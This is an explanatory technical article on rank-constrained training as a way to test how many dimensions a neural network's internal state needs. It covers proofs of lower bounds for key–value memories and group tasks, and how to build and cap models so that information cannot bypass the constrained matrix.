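# Rank-constrained training as a test of whether a model needs a representation of a given dimension

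## What the test asks and the ideas it rests on

Rank-constrained training tests whether a neural network needs an internal representation of a certain size to do a task. A neural network turns an input into an answer by computing intermediate arrays of numbers, called its internal activity, and training adjusts the network's weights until its answers are correct. Researchers often measure how many independent directions this activity occupies. If they find five, they still don't know whether the task required five or whether the network might have done just as well with four. To test this, they limit the network to four directions throughout training and measure how well it performs, then repeat with five and six.

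The distinction matters because a network can build a representation with more dimensions than it uses. In *The Gradient Does Not See Rank* (2026), Samuel Larson trained the same language model three times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Accuracy averaged about 81% and varied little between runs, but the effective number of directions in the model's internal matrix was 4, 12 and 13. Someone who saw only the run with 13 could easily have concluded that the task needs about 13 dimensions.

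### Matrices as stored states

A network can hold information in a vector, which is a list of numbers, or in a matrix, which is a grid of them. Multiplying a vector by a matrix produces another vector, and this makes a matrix usable as a memory. To record that a key vector k goes with a value vector v, one forms the grid whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢkⱼ (the outer product, written vkᵀ). To record K pairs, one adds up K such grids:

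Z = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_K k_Kᵀ

If the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying Z by k₁ returns v₁ exactly, because every other term is zero. Kohonen and Anderson both described memories of this kind in 1972. More recently, *Residual Matrix Transformers* (2025) replaces a transformer's residual stream (the running vector that layers read from and write to) with an outer-product matrix of this kind.

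The rank of such a matrix is the number of directions it uses. Any matrix acts on space in three stages: a rotation (possibly with a reflection), a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation. The stretch factors are its singular values. The matrix turns a ball of radius 1 into an ellipsoid whose half-axes are as long as the singular values. If a singular value is zero, the matrix flattens that direction completely, and no later processing of the output can recover what it held. The rank is therefore the number of non-zero singular values, which *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) describes as the number of dimensions that the transformation retains. The memory Z above has rank K if no key is a linear combination of the other keys and no value is a linear combination of the other values.

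How much a matrix of a given rank can store depends on what counts as a correct answer. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the capacity of an n×n memory depends on more than its n² adjustable entries. For example, suppose a memory stores eight keys at right angles to one another and eight values at right angles to one another. Returning all eight values exactly takes a matrix of rank 8, but rank 2 is enough if the task is only to pick the best match from a list of the eight values. To see this, let the angles θ₁ to θ₈ be evenly spaced round a circle, and let Z be the matrix for which key j scores cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) against value i. Z has rank 2, and every key scores highest against its own value. So "the task needs eight dimensions" has no definite meaning until someone states the readout (the rule that turns the state into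 an answer) and the score. The required dimension, d in what follows, is the smallest rank at which a proof allows exact success for a stated task, readout and score.

### Effective rank and stable rank

Rank is an awkward measure for trained networks because training tends to leave every singular value at least slightly above zero. A trained matrix therefore nearly always has full rank, and a singular value of 0.000001 counts as much as a singular value of 1. Roy and Vetterli had a related difficulty in signal processing, where they wanted to minimise rank by numerical methods but could not, because rank changes only in whole steps. Their effective rank is a smooth substitute. It is the exponential of the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly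 k. In every other case it is less than the rank, but never less than 1.

A matrix with singular values 1, 1 and 0.1 has rank 3. The singular values sum to 2.1, so their shares of the total are 0.476, 0.476 and 0.048. The entropy of these shares is about 0.852, which gives an effective rank of about 2.34. A third measure, the stable rank, is the sum of the squared singular values (the squared Frobenius norm) divided by the largest squared singular value. For this matrix, it is (1 + 1 + 0.01)/1 = 2.01. Tropp's *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) recommends stable rank for numerical work because it changes continuously with the matrix, and notes that it lies between 1 and the rank.

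The definition of "effective rank" varies between papers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) squares the singular values before turning them into shares, which lowers the example's effective rank to about 2.06. The table compares the four measures as the third singular value shrinks.

| Measure | Computed from | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0.1 | 1, 1, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of non-zero singular values | 3 | 3 | 3 |
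| Effective rank | entropy of the singular values' shares | 3.00 | 2.34 | 2.01 |
| Effective rank, squared variant | entropy of the squared values' shares | 3.00 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| Stable rank | sum of squares over largest square | 3.00 | 2.01 | 2.00 |

The choice of rank measure can change how many dimensions a task seems to need. In one of Larson's later experiments, on a task with required dimension 3, networks trained without any limit had states with an average effective rank of 2.85 but a stable rank of 2.16. A reader given only the stable rank might well have guessed that the task needed two dimensions.

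A deeper reason to keep effective rank and stable rank apart from rank is that multiplying by an invertible matrix can change them but never changes rank. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) shows that stable rank satisfies none of the fundamental properties of rank, including this one. Suppose the layer after our example matrix multiplies the third direction by ten and leaves the others alone. The singular values become 1, 1 and 1. The rank is still 3, but the effective rank rises from 2.34 to 3 and the stable rank from 2.01 to 3. A direction that looks negligible in the state can therefore contribute as much to the answer as any other if the readout amplifies it. This is why the method's proofs and training limits concern rank itself. Effective rank is useful for describing a trained state, but we can't use it to determine whether a weak direction is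 noise or contributes to the answer.

### The four steps

1. Prove a lower bound. For the chosen task, readout and score, show that no state of rank below d can succeed. If the task is to return K independent values exactly through a fixed linear readout, d equals K.
2. Force the information through one state. Build the model so that everything the answer draws from the input passes through a single matrix Z. If the readout can also reach the original input, a limit on Z means little, because the information has a way round it.
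3. Cap the rank during training. Hold Z to rank k or less at every training step, so that the weights adapt to the limit. Cutting the rank only after training (post-hoc truncation) tests whether a network that has already settled on one solution can cope when part of it disappears.
4. Compare the results. Train separate models at k = d−1, k = d and k = d+1, and also an anchor, the same model with no cap. For each, measure recovery, the fraction of test items whose output has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the correct target. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors or matrices point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

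If a model needs a representation of dimension d, its performance should jump when the rank cap rises from d−1 to d. When Larson trained 8×8 matrices to store four pairs, recovery never exceeded 0.0004 with the rank capped at 3 but reached 0.97 with the cap at 4.

The other two models help to interpret the jump. If recovery stays low at d and returns only at d+1, a state of the proved minimum size was not enough for this model and training procedure, and one has to find out why. If recovery is about the same at d and d+1, the extra dimension did not help. The uncapped model, the anchor, helps to show whether the cap is responsible for low recovery. If recovery is 0.65 both at rank d and in the uncapped model, the cap is an unlikely cause, and the training should be examined next.

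### A theorem, an experiment and an observation

A loose summary of results of this kind, like "the network needs d dimensions", can mean any of three different claims, each supported by a different kind of evidence.

No model of this class can succeed below d. This is a theorem that holds for every setting of the weights, including those that no training run will reach, so a failed run at d−1 adds no support for it. In Larson's experiments on finite groups, no state of rank d−1 could achieve a cosine similarity above 0.894, so it was certain before training began that recovery at the 0.9 threshold would be zero, as Larson acknowledges. The run at d−1 is still worth doing as a check, because a score above the maximum possible for that rank would mean that information was leaking past the state, or that the code or the proof contained a mistake.

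Training's success at d is an experimental result. A lower bound does not guarantee that a rank-d solution exists, and even if one does, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which improves the weights in small steps, may never find it. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) separates these two issues in a related setting, where trainable models imitate finite-state machines. It proves that n dimensions are enough to imitate a machine with n states. For an addition task with an 11-state machine, the experiments tried state sizes of 5, 8, 11, 14 and 17, and every size except 5 reached the test's limit of 5,000 digits. Eleven dimensions were therefore enough, as the theorem implies, and apparently more than the task required, though the paper notes that finite tests do not establish exact success on every input. The failure at 5 is harder to interpret because no lower bound rules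 out a five-dimensional solution, so either no solution exists or training missed it. The paper leaves open both the minimum dimension and whether training can get near it. A proved lower bound of d would remove the doubt about whether a solution exists at any smaller size, because it shows that none does.

Finding that an unconstrained model uses d dimensions only describes the particular networks that were trained. The result depends on the measure, as the gap between 2.85 and 2.16 shows, and can vary with the seed. By the theorem, a network that succeeds exactly must have a state of rank at least d, but it may use more. Even when the effective rank is close to d, several weak directions may be left over, and measuring the rank cannot show whether the answer depends on them. Training with the rank capped at d tests this. If the capped model does as well as the anchor, the leftover directions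 were dispensable, at least for a network that had the chance to learn without them.

### Where the test comes from

The method grew out of a negative result. *The Gradient Does Not See Rank*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), studied a version of the language model GPT-2 that does its intermediate reasoning in internal matrices instead of written words. One hypothesis was that such matrices hold several lines of reasoning at once, in which case a harder problem should need a higher rank. Larson reduced the rank of the trained matrices and found that accuracy hardly changed. But there was no proof that the task, a set of logic questions called ProsQA, needed more than one dimension. The result was therefore consistent both with a model that ignored rank and with a task that one direction could solve. Larson pointed out that a task with a provable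 requirement would help to separate these explanations, but did not have one at that scale.

Two preprints followed in September 2026, both on small synthetic tasks chosen because they have such a requirement. In one task, a network stores K key–value pairs. In the other, it keeps track of a sequence of operations from a finite group, such as the rotations that carry a cube onto itself. The target dimension for the second task is the dimension of the group's minimal faithful representation, which is the size of the smallest real matrices that multiply as the group's elements do, with a different matrix for each element. This dimension ranges from 2 to 5 across the five groups tested.

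Larson is the sole author of all three papers, and the group experiments reuse the measurement setup from the key–value experiments, so agreement between the two preprints is weaker evidence than agreement between separate laboratories would be. Only the workshop paper has a conference listing, and workshops usually review submissions more lightly than the main conference does. The ICML listing gives the paper's three-run accuracy as 81.5 ± 1.2%, while its preprint version gives 81.0 ± 2.0%, a difference too small to affect the argument.

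There appears to be no independent replication or published response. The nearest related work, Dobson and Ragni's *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), studies networks that read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state forward. They measured how many independent directions of the input still influence the final state. In two familiar designs with 200-dimensional states, the stable rank of that influence levelled off far below 200. In untrained networks of a third design, which shifts each input into its own block of the state, it kept growing with the length of the sequence. Only the shifting design reliably solved their two memory tasks, one of which was to reproduce ten symbols after a gap of 100 or 250 blank steps. This fits the idea that a state must preserve enough independent directions, but the three designs differ in much more than rank. For instance, the shifting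 network has no learned recurrent weights and never mixes one input with another. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of rank from these other differences. Capping the rank of an otherwise identical model is meant to isolate that effect.

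## Prove how many dimensions the task needs

An experimenter has to know d before training, because the choice of rank caps depends on it. The proof is easiest for the memory described above, in which a matrix Z stores K key–value pairs and a fixed multiplication reads them back.

### Storing key–value pairs

Place the K keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K_mat, and the values in the same order as the columns of V_mat. Multiplying Z by K_mat applies Z to each key in turn, so a memory that returns every value exactly satisfies

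Z K_mat = V_mat

Each column of V_mat is therefore an output of Z, and the outputs of Z fill only rank(Z) dimensions. If the values are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, they span K dimensions. So

K = rank(V_mat) = rank(Z K_mat) ≤ rank(Z)

In *When the Gradient Sees Rank*, Larson (2026) uses this inequality to set d for the stored-pair experiments and credits it to Kohonen's and Anderson's 1972 papers.

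For two pairs with values v₁ = (1, 2, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1, 1), a matrix of rank 1 is below the bound and cannot return both values. It has the form abᵀ, so multiplying it by any key gives a multiple of a, but v₁ and v₂ point in different directions. If the keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the rank-2 matrix whose columns are v₁, v₂ and zero returns both.

We can now add a third key, (0, 0, 1). If its value is (1, 3, 1), rank 2 is still enough, because (1, 3, 1) is v₁ + v₂. If its value is (0, 0, 1), the three values are independent and the memory needs rank 3. So finding the required rank means checking whether the values are independent as well as counting the pairs.

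Independent keys also guarantee that a solution of rank K exists. If the third key were (1, 1, 0), the sum of the first two, Z would return v₁ + v₂ for it whatever the rank of Z, so no matrix could return (0, 0, 1). When the keys are independent, have length one and are at right angles, the solution is the sum of outer products given earlier. For other independent keys, it is V_mat multiplied by the pseudo-inverse of K_mat. The rank of these solutions equals the lower bound, so d is exactly K.

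Larson draws new random keys and values for every test episode. Up to n random vectors in n dimensions are linearly independent with probability 1. With more than n pairs, the bound stops rising, and no n×n matrix can store the pairs exactly, whatever its rank. The inequality also applies only to exact recall. Finding how close a state of rank K−1 can come to the right values requires a separate calculation, which depends on the score.

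### Multiplying the elements of a group

In the second task, a network keeps track of a sequence of symmetries. An equilateral triangle, for example, can be moved in six ways that leave it covering the same outline: leaving it alone, turning it by 120° or 240°, or flipping it over any of three axes. Doing any two of these moves in a row has the same effect as one of the six, and each can be undone by one of the six. A set of operations with these properties is a group. This one is called S₃ because the six moves correspond to the six ways to rearrange the triangle's three corners. In general, Sₙ contains all rearrangements of n objects, and Aₙ contains the half that can be made with an even number of swaps.

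Matrices can stand for the moves. Let r be the turn by 120°, with rows (−1/2, −√3/2) and (√3/2, −1/2), and let s be the flip over the horizontal axis, with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). Multiplying the matrices combines the moves, and the order matters:

- rs has rows (−1/2, √3/2) and (√3/2, 1/2)
- sr has rows (−1/2, −√3/2) and (−√3/2, 1/2)

Both products are flips, but over different axes. In the group task, a network reads a word, a sequence of group elements such as r, s, s, r, and must output the matrix of their product. *The Rank the Task Demands* (Larson, 2026) uses words of one to eight elements.

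The target dimension, d_min, is the size of the group's minimal faithful representation, meaning the smallest real matrices that can stand for its elements in this way and keep them all distinct. For S3, d_min is 2. The triangle matrices show that 2 is enough. One dimension is too few because 1×1 matrices are single numbers, which give the same product in either order, so rs and sr would get the same number even though they are different moves. The values for the five groups in the experiments are as follows.

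| Group | Elements | d_min | Matrices of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 6 | 2 | rotations and reflections of a triangle |
| S4 | 24 | 3 | rotations of a cube |
| A5 | 60 | 3 | rotations of an icosahedron |
| S5 | 120 | 4 | rearrangements of five coordinates that sum to zero |
| A6 | 360 | 5 | even rearrangements of six coordinates that sum to zero |

The last two rows use a general construction. Rearranging n coordinates leaves the vector (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged, so one can drop that direction and keep only the vectors whose coordinates sum to zero. These vectors form a space of n−1 dimensions.

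Showing that no smaller dimension works takes more effort. After a change of axes, any finite group of invertible 2×2 real matrices consists of rotations and reflections of the plane. The rotations commute with each other and make up at least half of the group. If S4 and A5 could be written as groups of such matrices, S4 would have at least 12 elements that all commute with each other, and A5 would have at least 30. The largest sets of commuting elements in S4 and A5 have only four and five elements, so two dimensions are not enough for either group.

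S5 does not match any symmetry group in three dimensions. The full symmetry group of the icosahedron, including reflections, has 120 elements, as S5 does, but one of them, the reflection of every point through the centre, commutes with all the others. In S5 only the identity does that. The other three-dimensional symmetry groups of this size belong to prisms and similar shapes, and contain at least 30 rotations that all commute with each other, whereas S5 has at most six such elements. For A6, standard tables list no representations between dimension 1, where every element becomes the number 1, and dimension 5.

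Restricting the matrices to real entries also affects the number of dimensions needed. A single complex number can represent each of a triangle's three rotations, but representing them with real entries requires 2×2 matrices.

Larson included both S4 and A5 because they have the same d_min but differ in other ways. A5 has more than twice as many elements as S4. It is also non-solvable, which means it cannot be built up in stages from commutative groups, and complexity theorists consider its products harder to track. If networks needed more dimensions for A5 than for S4, one of these differences would be a likely reason.

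### The chosen target sets the group bound

The lower bound in the group experiments follows directly from the rank of the target matrices. Each target matrix preserves lengths, so all its singular values equal 1 and it has full rank. A state that reproduces a 3×3 target must therefore have rank at least 3. The scoring allows for a different overall scale and choice of axes, but neither changes the rank.

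This argument doesn't depend on d_min being the minimum. S3 can also be represented with 6×6 matrices, by letting each element rearrange the list of all six elements. If Larson had chosen those as targets, the same argument would have given a required rank of 6 for the same group. The required rank also depends on what fills the spare rows and columns of the state. The states have two more rows and two more columns than the targets, and the rank-cap tests fill that space with zeros. Filling it with an identity matrix instead would raise the required rank by 2.

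Larson concedes that the rank requirements apply to the chosen target and scoring, not to every possible way of encoding the group. The encoder reads the whole word at once and outputs one state, so it never has to multiply one state by another. It could in principle identify the product in some other way and then output the matrix it was trained to produce.

Under a different design, the group itself would require states of rank at least d_min. Suppose a model had to combine words by multiplying their states, so that Z(g)Z(h) = Z(gh), and had to keep all the states distinct. Let e be the identity element. Then Z(e)Z(e) = Z(e), so Z(e) is a projection onto a space of some dimension r. Since Z(g) = Z(e)Z(g)Z(e), every other state acts inside that space, and because each element has an inverse, every state has rank r. Restricted to that space, the states are distinct r×r matrices that multiply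 as the group does, so r can't be smaller than d_min, by the definition of d_min. This bound follows from how the model has to use its states, regardless of which matrices the experimenter chooses. Larson's experiments do not impose this condition, so their results concern learning to write a given matrix of rank d_min.

### A different readout can remove the bound

The requirement can fall to two dimensions if the network only has to output the product's label. The labels for the 60 elements of A5 can be placed 6° apart on a unit circle, as the eight values were in the earlier example. The state supplies a unit vector pointing at the correct label, and the readout picks the label with the largest dot product (argmax decoding). The correct label scores 1 and its nearest neighbours score cos 6°, about 0.9945, so the correct label always wins by about 0.0055.

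Two numbers therefore identify any element of A5, although d_min is 3. Storing both in the first column of an otherwise empty state would give the state rank 1. The output must be precise, because one that points more than 3° away from the correct label produces the wrong answer. For the 360 elements of A6, the margin falls to about 0.00015. Such a code might be hard for a network to learn, but difficulty in training does not establish a lower bound on the number of dimensions the task needs.

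The state doesn't need the second number if the readout can add a different constant to each label's score. If the state is a single number z, the readout can give label j the score 2jz − j². This equals z² − (z − j)², so the label nearest to z has the highest score. One number can therefore distinguish arbitrarily many labels, at least in exact arithmetic.

The same freedom raises the number of key–value pairs a matrix can store. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied an n×n matrix that must pick the right output for each input from a fixed list. They gave inputs and outputs random vectors of length one and built the matrix by adding the outer products of the pairs. A rough calculation shows why it can store many more than n pairs. In the correct output's score, the pair being recalled contributes 1, and every other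 pair contributes the product of two overlaps between random vectors. Each overlap is around 1/√n, so the product is around 1/n, with a random sign. Over p pairs these products largely cancel, leaving a total of about √p/n. The correct output scores highest as long as this total is well below 1, so p can approach n², apart from logarithmic factors.

If the matrix has rank m, the interference grows to about √(p/(mn)), and the memory can hold about mn pairs. Nichani and colleagues prove this, again up to logarithmic factors. A 1,000×1,000 memory of rank 10 can therefore hold about 10,000 pairs, whereas exact recall of independent values stops at 10. They also trained full matrices and found that the largest number of pairs each could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to n², again apart from a logarithmic factor.

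This limits where the stored-pair bound applies. A language model chooses its next word from a fixed vocabulary, which resembles argmax decoding more than exact recall, so the inequality K ≤ rank(Z) is no reason to think that a layer storing 10,000 facts needs rank 10,000. For the same reason, Larson's experiments compare the output with the true vector and never involve choosing from a list.

It may also become possible to prove a required rank for argmax decoding. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) gives the capacity of a full-rank memory as the number of pairs p at which p log p = n²/2. With natural logarithms and n = 100, that is roughly 750 pairs. No matrix succeeds above such a threshold, so an experimenter could use a similar formula for matrices of rank m to find which ranks are too small. But the formula describes random vectors in the limit of large n, and a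 test for a difference of one dimension needs more precision than that. For matrices of limited rank, the proof also covers only a simplified model that removes the correlations between inputs competing for the same outputs. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that this simplification leaves the capacity unchanged.

### Lower bounds for linear sequence models

The Hankel matrix gives a general way to find the required dimension for models that read a sequence one symbol at a time and update their state linearly. Let f be a function that assigns a number to every string of symbols. Its Hankel matrix has a row for every possible beginning p and a column for every possible ending s, and the entry in row p and column s is f(ps), the value of f for the two joined together.

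A weighted automaton is a linear model of this kind. It has a starting vector α, a matrix for each symbol and a final vector β, and its output for the string abc is αᵀA_aA_bA_cβ. If the state has n numbers, cutting this product at any point gives a row of n numbers that depends only on the beginning of the string and a column of n numbers that depends only on the ending. Each entry of the Hankel matrix is the dot product of one such row and one such column. The Hankel matrix is therefore a matrix with n columns times a matrix with n rows, so its rank is at most n, for the same reason that K was at most rank(Z).

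The converse also holds. The rank of the Hankel matrix equals the smallest number of states that a weighted automaton for f can have, a result that *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* (2022) credits to Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974). The rank of any finite part of the matrix is a lower bound on that number, so an experimenter doesn't need the whole infinite matrix.

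The triangle shows how much this number depends on the question. If one marked corner starts at (1, 0) and f is its horizontal position after a sequence of turns and flips, then f is either 1 or −1/2. The beginning of a sequence affects f only through which of the three positions it leaves the corner in, and the ending only through which position it would carry back to (1, 0). So the table repeats one 3×3 block, with 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. Each row sums to zero, and the block has rank 2.

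If f instead equals 1 when the marked corner is back at its starting place and 0 otherwise, the block becomes the 3×3 identity matrix, and the model needs three dimensions. If f equals 1 only when all three corners are back, each of the six elements has exactly one element that undoes it, so the rank is 6. All three cases use the same group and the same moves, and differ only in the number the model has to output.

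*Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (Li, Precup and Rabusseau, 2020) extends the bound to a family of neural networks. In a second-order recurrent network, each update multiplies the current state by the current input. The paper shows that if these networks have no nonlinear activation function and take symbols as inputs, they compute the same functions as weighted automata, with one hidden unit for each state. The smallest hidden size that can compute a function is therefore the function's Hankel rank. The proof depends on linearity throughout, including in the readout. If the readout applied a threshold at 1/2, for example, the two-dimensional model of the corner's horizontal position could also report whether the corner was back at its start.

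### Lower bounds from continuity

A bound based on continuity doesn't require a linear readout. Neural networks are usually continuous functions, so a small change in the input cannot make the output jump. In *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) used this property to ask how many numbers a network needs to describe a rotation. They define a representation as a map g from rotations to lists of numbers, together with a map f back, such that f(g(x)) = x for every rotation x. The representation is continuous if g is continuous.

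A rotation in the plane has one degree of freedom, so a single angle between 0° and 360° can describe it. Turns of 359.9° and 0.1° are almost the same rotation, but the two numbers are far apart, so a network's output must jump between them if it outputs the angle. Using (cos θ, sin θ) removes the jump but takes two numbers.

Rotations in three dimensions have three degrees of freedom but need five numbers to be represented continuously. The set of these rotations has the topology of real projective 3-space. By a standard theorem, this space fits inside five-dimensional space without tearing or overlapping itself, but not inside four-dimensional space. Every representation with four or fewer numbers is therefore discontinuous. Quaternions, a common choice in graphics, describe a rotation with four numbers. In the convention that Zhou and colleagues analyse, one of those numbers jumps from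 1 to −1 as a turn about a fixed axis passes 180°.

They then trained a network to convert a rotation matrix into each representation, with a fixed formula to convert it back, and tested it on 100,000 rotations. With five or six numbers, no error exceeded 2°. With quaternions, an axis and an angle, or Euler angles (three successive turns), most errors were below 25° but some reached 180°. These discontinuous representations had average errors up to 6 to 14 times as large as the five- and six-number ones. The pattern fits the theorem, since a continuous network can follow a discontinuous target closely almost everywhere and still fail badly near the jump, a failure that an average alone would understate.

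The experiments test the bound less directly than a rank sweep would. The theorem rules out every four-number representation, but the experiments tested only a few familiar ones, and each had its own formula for converting back, so the formulas varied along with the dimensions. The smallest possible size was also not always the best. When the task was to estimate the rotation between two sets of points on the surface of an aeroplane, the five-number representation beat the three- and four-number ones but did worse than the six-number one. The researchers suggest that the projection they used to eliminate the sixth number distorts the training signal. If so, better results at d+1 need not mean that the proof missed a dimension.

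The five in this theorem is the length of a list of numbers, not the rank of a matrix. A rotation matrix, for example, has nine entries and rank 3. A 5×5 state of rank 1 can hold all five numbers in its first column, so it could represent any rotation continuously if a nonlinear readout decoded it. Larson's states for S4 and A5 are 5×5. The continuity bound also doesn't apply to those groups. The 60 rotations in A5 are isolated from one another, so a continuous map can send them to 60 points on a line. The bound matters when the network has to handle every rotation in between.

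### A construction gives only an upper bound

All these proofs rule out every state below a certain size. A construction shows only that one particular state works, so a smaller one might work too. The two are easy to confuse because either result can be summarized as "an 11-state machine takes 11 dimensions".

The addition experiment in *Differentiable Exact Learning* shows what can go wrong without a proof. The construction gives each state of the machine its own coordinate. A single 1 marks the current state, and a matrix for each input symbol moves the 1 to the next state. The machine has 11 states, so 11 coordinates are enough. But a controller with only eight hidden dimensions also passed the 5,000-digit tests, which required it to match every action of the original machine on ten random pairs of numbers and on the four pairs in which each number repeats a single binary digit.

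The task might need fewer than 11 dimensions. Eleven is the number of states in one hand-designed adding machine, and a different machine might add correctly with fewer. The controller chooses its actions by argmax, so the vectors for different states don't have to be orthogonal or even linearly independent. The controller also never reads most of the possible strings of symbols, because its own moves determine which symbol it reads next. A lower bound would have to account for all this and for the precision of the arithmetic. The upper bound also depends on precision. For a variant that expresses its transitions as probabilities, the proof uses 12 dimensions in exact arithmetic but only 11 with suitable rounding.

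Someone who believed the task needed 11 dimensions would train at 10, 11 and 12. A ten-dimensional model can contain the successful eight-dimensional controller with two dimensions unused, so a solution that passes the tests exists at all three sizes. If training failed at 10, the failure would seem to confirm a requirement that nobody has proved. If it succeeded, the experimenter might waste time searching for a leak in the model.

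## Build a model that cannot avoid the constraint

A lower bound of d applies to a trained network only if the network meets the proof's assumptions. For stored pairs, the proof assumes that one matrix Z holds all the information from the input used in the answer, and that the answer is Z times a key. A network that breaks either assumption may succeed with the rank of Z capped below d, and the experimenter might then conclude that the task needs fewer dimensions than it does.

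### How information gets round a cap

Transformers rely on attention, which lets each position in a sequence draw information from other positions. If the decoder, the part of the network that produces the answer, can attend to the input, it can find the key there and copy its value. Z then contributes nothing, so capping its rank has no effect.

A learned readout can get around the cap on Z's rank even when the output depends on the input only through Z. Suppose a network must output the rotation of the plane by an angle θ, which is the rank-2 matrix with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). The encoder, which writes Z, can put cos θ and sin θ in the first column and zeros in the second, giving Z rank 1. A readout that treats Z as a list of four numbers can then keep the first column and fill the second with −sin θ and cos θ. The output has rank 2, even though the readout is linear in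 Z's entries.

An n×n matrix of rank k has k(2n − k) independently adjustable numbers, so an 8×8 matrix of rank 3 has 39. A learned readout can use all of them. Multiplying Z by a key gives no access to this extra capacity, because the outputs for all possible keys span only k dimensions.

A small adjustment after the cap can raise the rank. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1, but adding 1 to every entry gives a matrix with rows (2, 3) and (3, 5), which has rank 2. The cap should therefore be the last operation on Z before the readout.

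A model with several states can also divide the information among them, so six matrices capped at rank 1 can together hold six directions. The GPT-2 model in *The Gradient Does Not See Rank* could avoid the constraint in all three ways, because it had six 16×16 matrices, a learned readout that turned each matrix into a vector of 768 numbers, and attention to the original question.

In one of that paper's control experiments, Larson trained an ordinary GPT-2, without matrices, on the same logic questions and replaced its internal vectors at six corresponding positions with random noise. Accuracy over three seeds averaged 79.0% with the noise and 78.9% without it, so limiting the rank of what this model stored at those positions could hardly have affected its answers.

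### One state and a fixed readout

Larson closes these routes in the later stored-pair experiments by giving the model a single state and a readout with nothing to learn:

1. A small Transformer encoder receives the K key–value pairs.
2. The encoder has n learned query vectors, one for each row of Z. Each query gathers information from the pairs by attention and produces its row.
3. In the capped runs, the program reduces Z to rank k.
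4. The decoder receives only Z and a key kⱼ, and outputs Zkⱼ. It has no trained weights.
5. Training minimises one minus the cosine similarity between Zkⱼ and the correct value vⱼ.

The encoder can write a matrix of any rank up to n. Larson could have made it sum the outer products vⱼkⱼᵀ, but then Z would have had rank at most K by design, and a rank near K in an uncapped model would have been little evidence of what training does. Some language models build their states this way, adding one outer product for each token, so after t tokens the state has rank at most t whatever the task requires.

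In the group experiments, the output is Z itself. Larson's states range from 4×4 for S3 to 7×7 for A6. Each has two more rows and columns than the target needs, so an uncapped model has room to use extra dimensions.

All the models in the two later papers have fewer than a million parameters (adjustable numbers). One that writes 16×16 states has 170,896, while the smallest GPT-2 in the earlier paper has 124 million. Small models take little compute to train, so training can be repeated at many caps, but a narrow encoder can also cap the rank. Suppose each of n queries produces a vector of w numbers, and a linear layer with no constant term turns it into a row of Z. Then Z is the product of an n×w matrix and a w×n matrix, so its rank is at most w. An encoder of width 64 built this way could not write a 128×128 state of rank 100. Larson used a width of 64 when testing larger states, but the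 largest was 64×64 and held only 16 pairs, so this limit would not have applied.

To check that the decoder depends only on Z and the key, Larson corrupts the stored input after the encoder has written Z, then runs the decoder again. The output is bit-for-bit identical. The match must be exact because even a tiny difference would mean the decoder still had a connection to the input that training could strengthen. The group models passed a similar test.

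The check covers only what the experimenter corrupts. If the encoder had saved a second summary of the input and the test left it intact, the output would not change and the experimenter would miss the leak. The check also cannot detect a learned readout that rebuilds a higher-rank answer from Z, since that readout never uses the original input. An experimenter should therefore corrupt everything except Z and the key, and inspect the readout separately. Swapping in the Z from another episode while keeping the input and key fixed also helps, because the output should then be the new Z times that key.

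### Three ways to impose the cap

Larson's capped runs **truncate the singular values** of Z. At every training step, the program computes the singular value decomposition (SVD) Z = USVᵀ, where U and V hold perpendicular directions called singular vectors and S holds the singular values. It keeps the k largest singular values and sets the rest to zero, which gives the closest matrix to Z with rank at most k. It then backpropagates through the truncation, working backwards from the loss to find how each weight should change.

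Truncation limits the rank of each state separately, so different inputs can use different sets of k directions. The encoder is the same at every cap and in the uncapped anchor, which makes the runs easy to compare. However, truncation requires an SVD for every state, and the gradient can become unstable.

**Z can be built as a product of two thin matrices.** The encoder outputs two n×k matrices, A and B, and the model computes Z = ABᵀ. This allows exactly the matrices of rank k or less, as truncation does, but needs no SVD. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Z, the gradients for A and B are GB and GᵀA. Neither requires division, so nearly equal singular values cause no special difficulty.

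Training can still go wrong if a column of A and the matching column of B are both close to zero, because both then receive almost no gradient and the model may behave as if its cap were k−1. The scales of A and B can also diverge. Doubling A and halving B leaves Z unchanged but halves the gradient for A and doubles the gradient for B. The encoder has to output 2nk numbers, so its output layer changes size with the cap. The layer stays the same size if the encoder always outputs A and B at full size and all columns after the first k are set to zero.

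Both methods become harder to train when the smallest kept singular value is close to zero. *A Geometric Approach to Dynamical Model-Order Reduction* (2017) shows that the set of rank-k matrices has a maximum curvature of 1 divided by that singular value. A training step that is safe for a state with k strong directions may therefore be too large if one of the k directions is weak.

One way to build in the constraint is to narrow a layer. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026) did this in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Their encoder produces a vector z of D numbers, and a fixed D×k matrix B reduces it to k numbers, h = Bᵀz. The layers that choose actions and estimate future rewards receive only h.

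A bottleneck layer of width k lets only k numbers through and makes every input share the same k axes. This is much stricter than a rank cap in one way, since an 8×8 state of rank 4 has 48 adjustable numbers and a layer of width 4 has four. But the layers after the bottleneck are trained and may be nonlinear, so they can turn those four numbers into a matrix of any rank.

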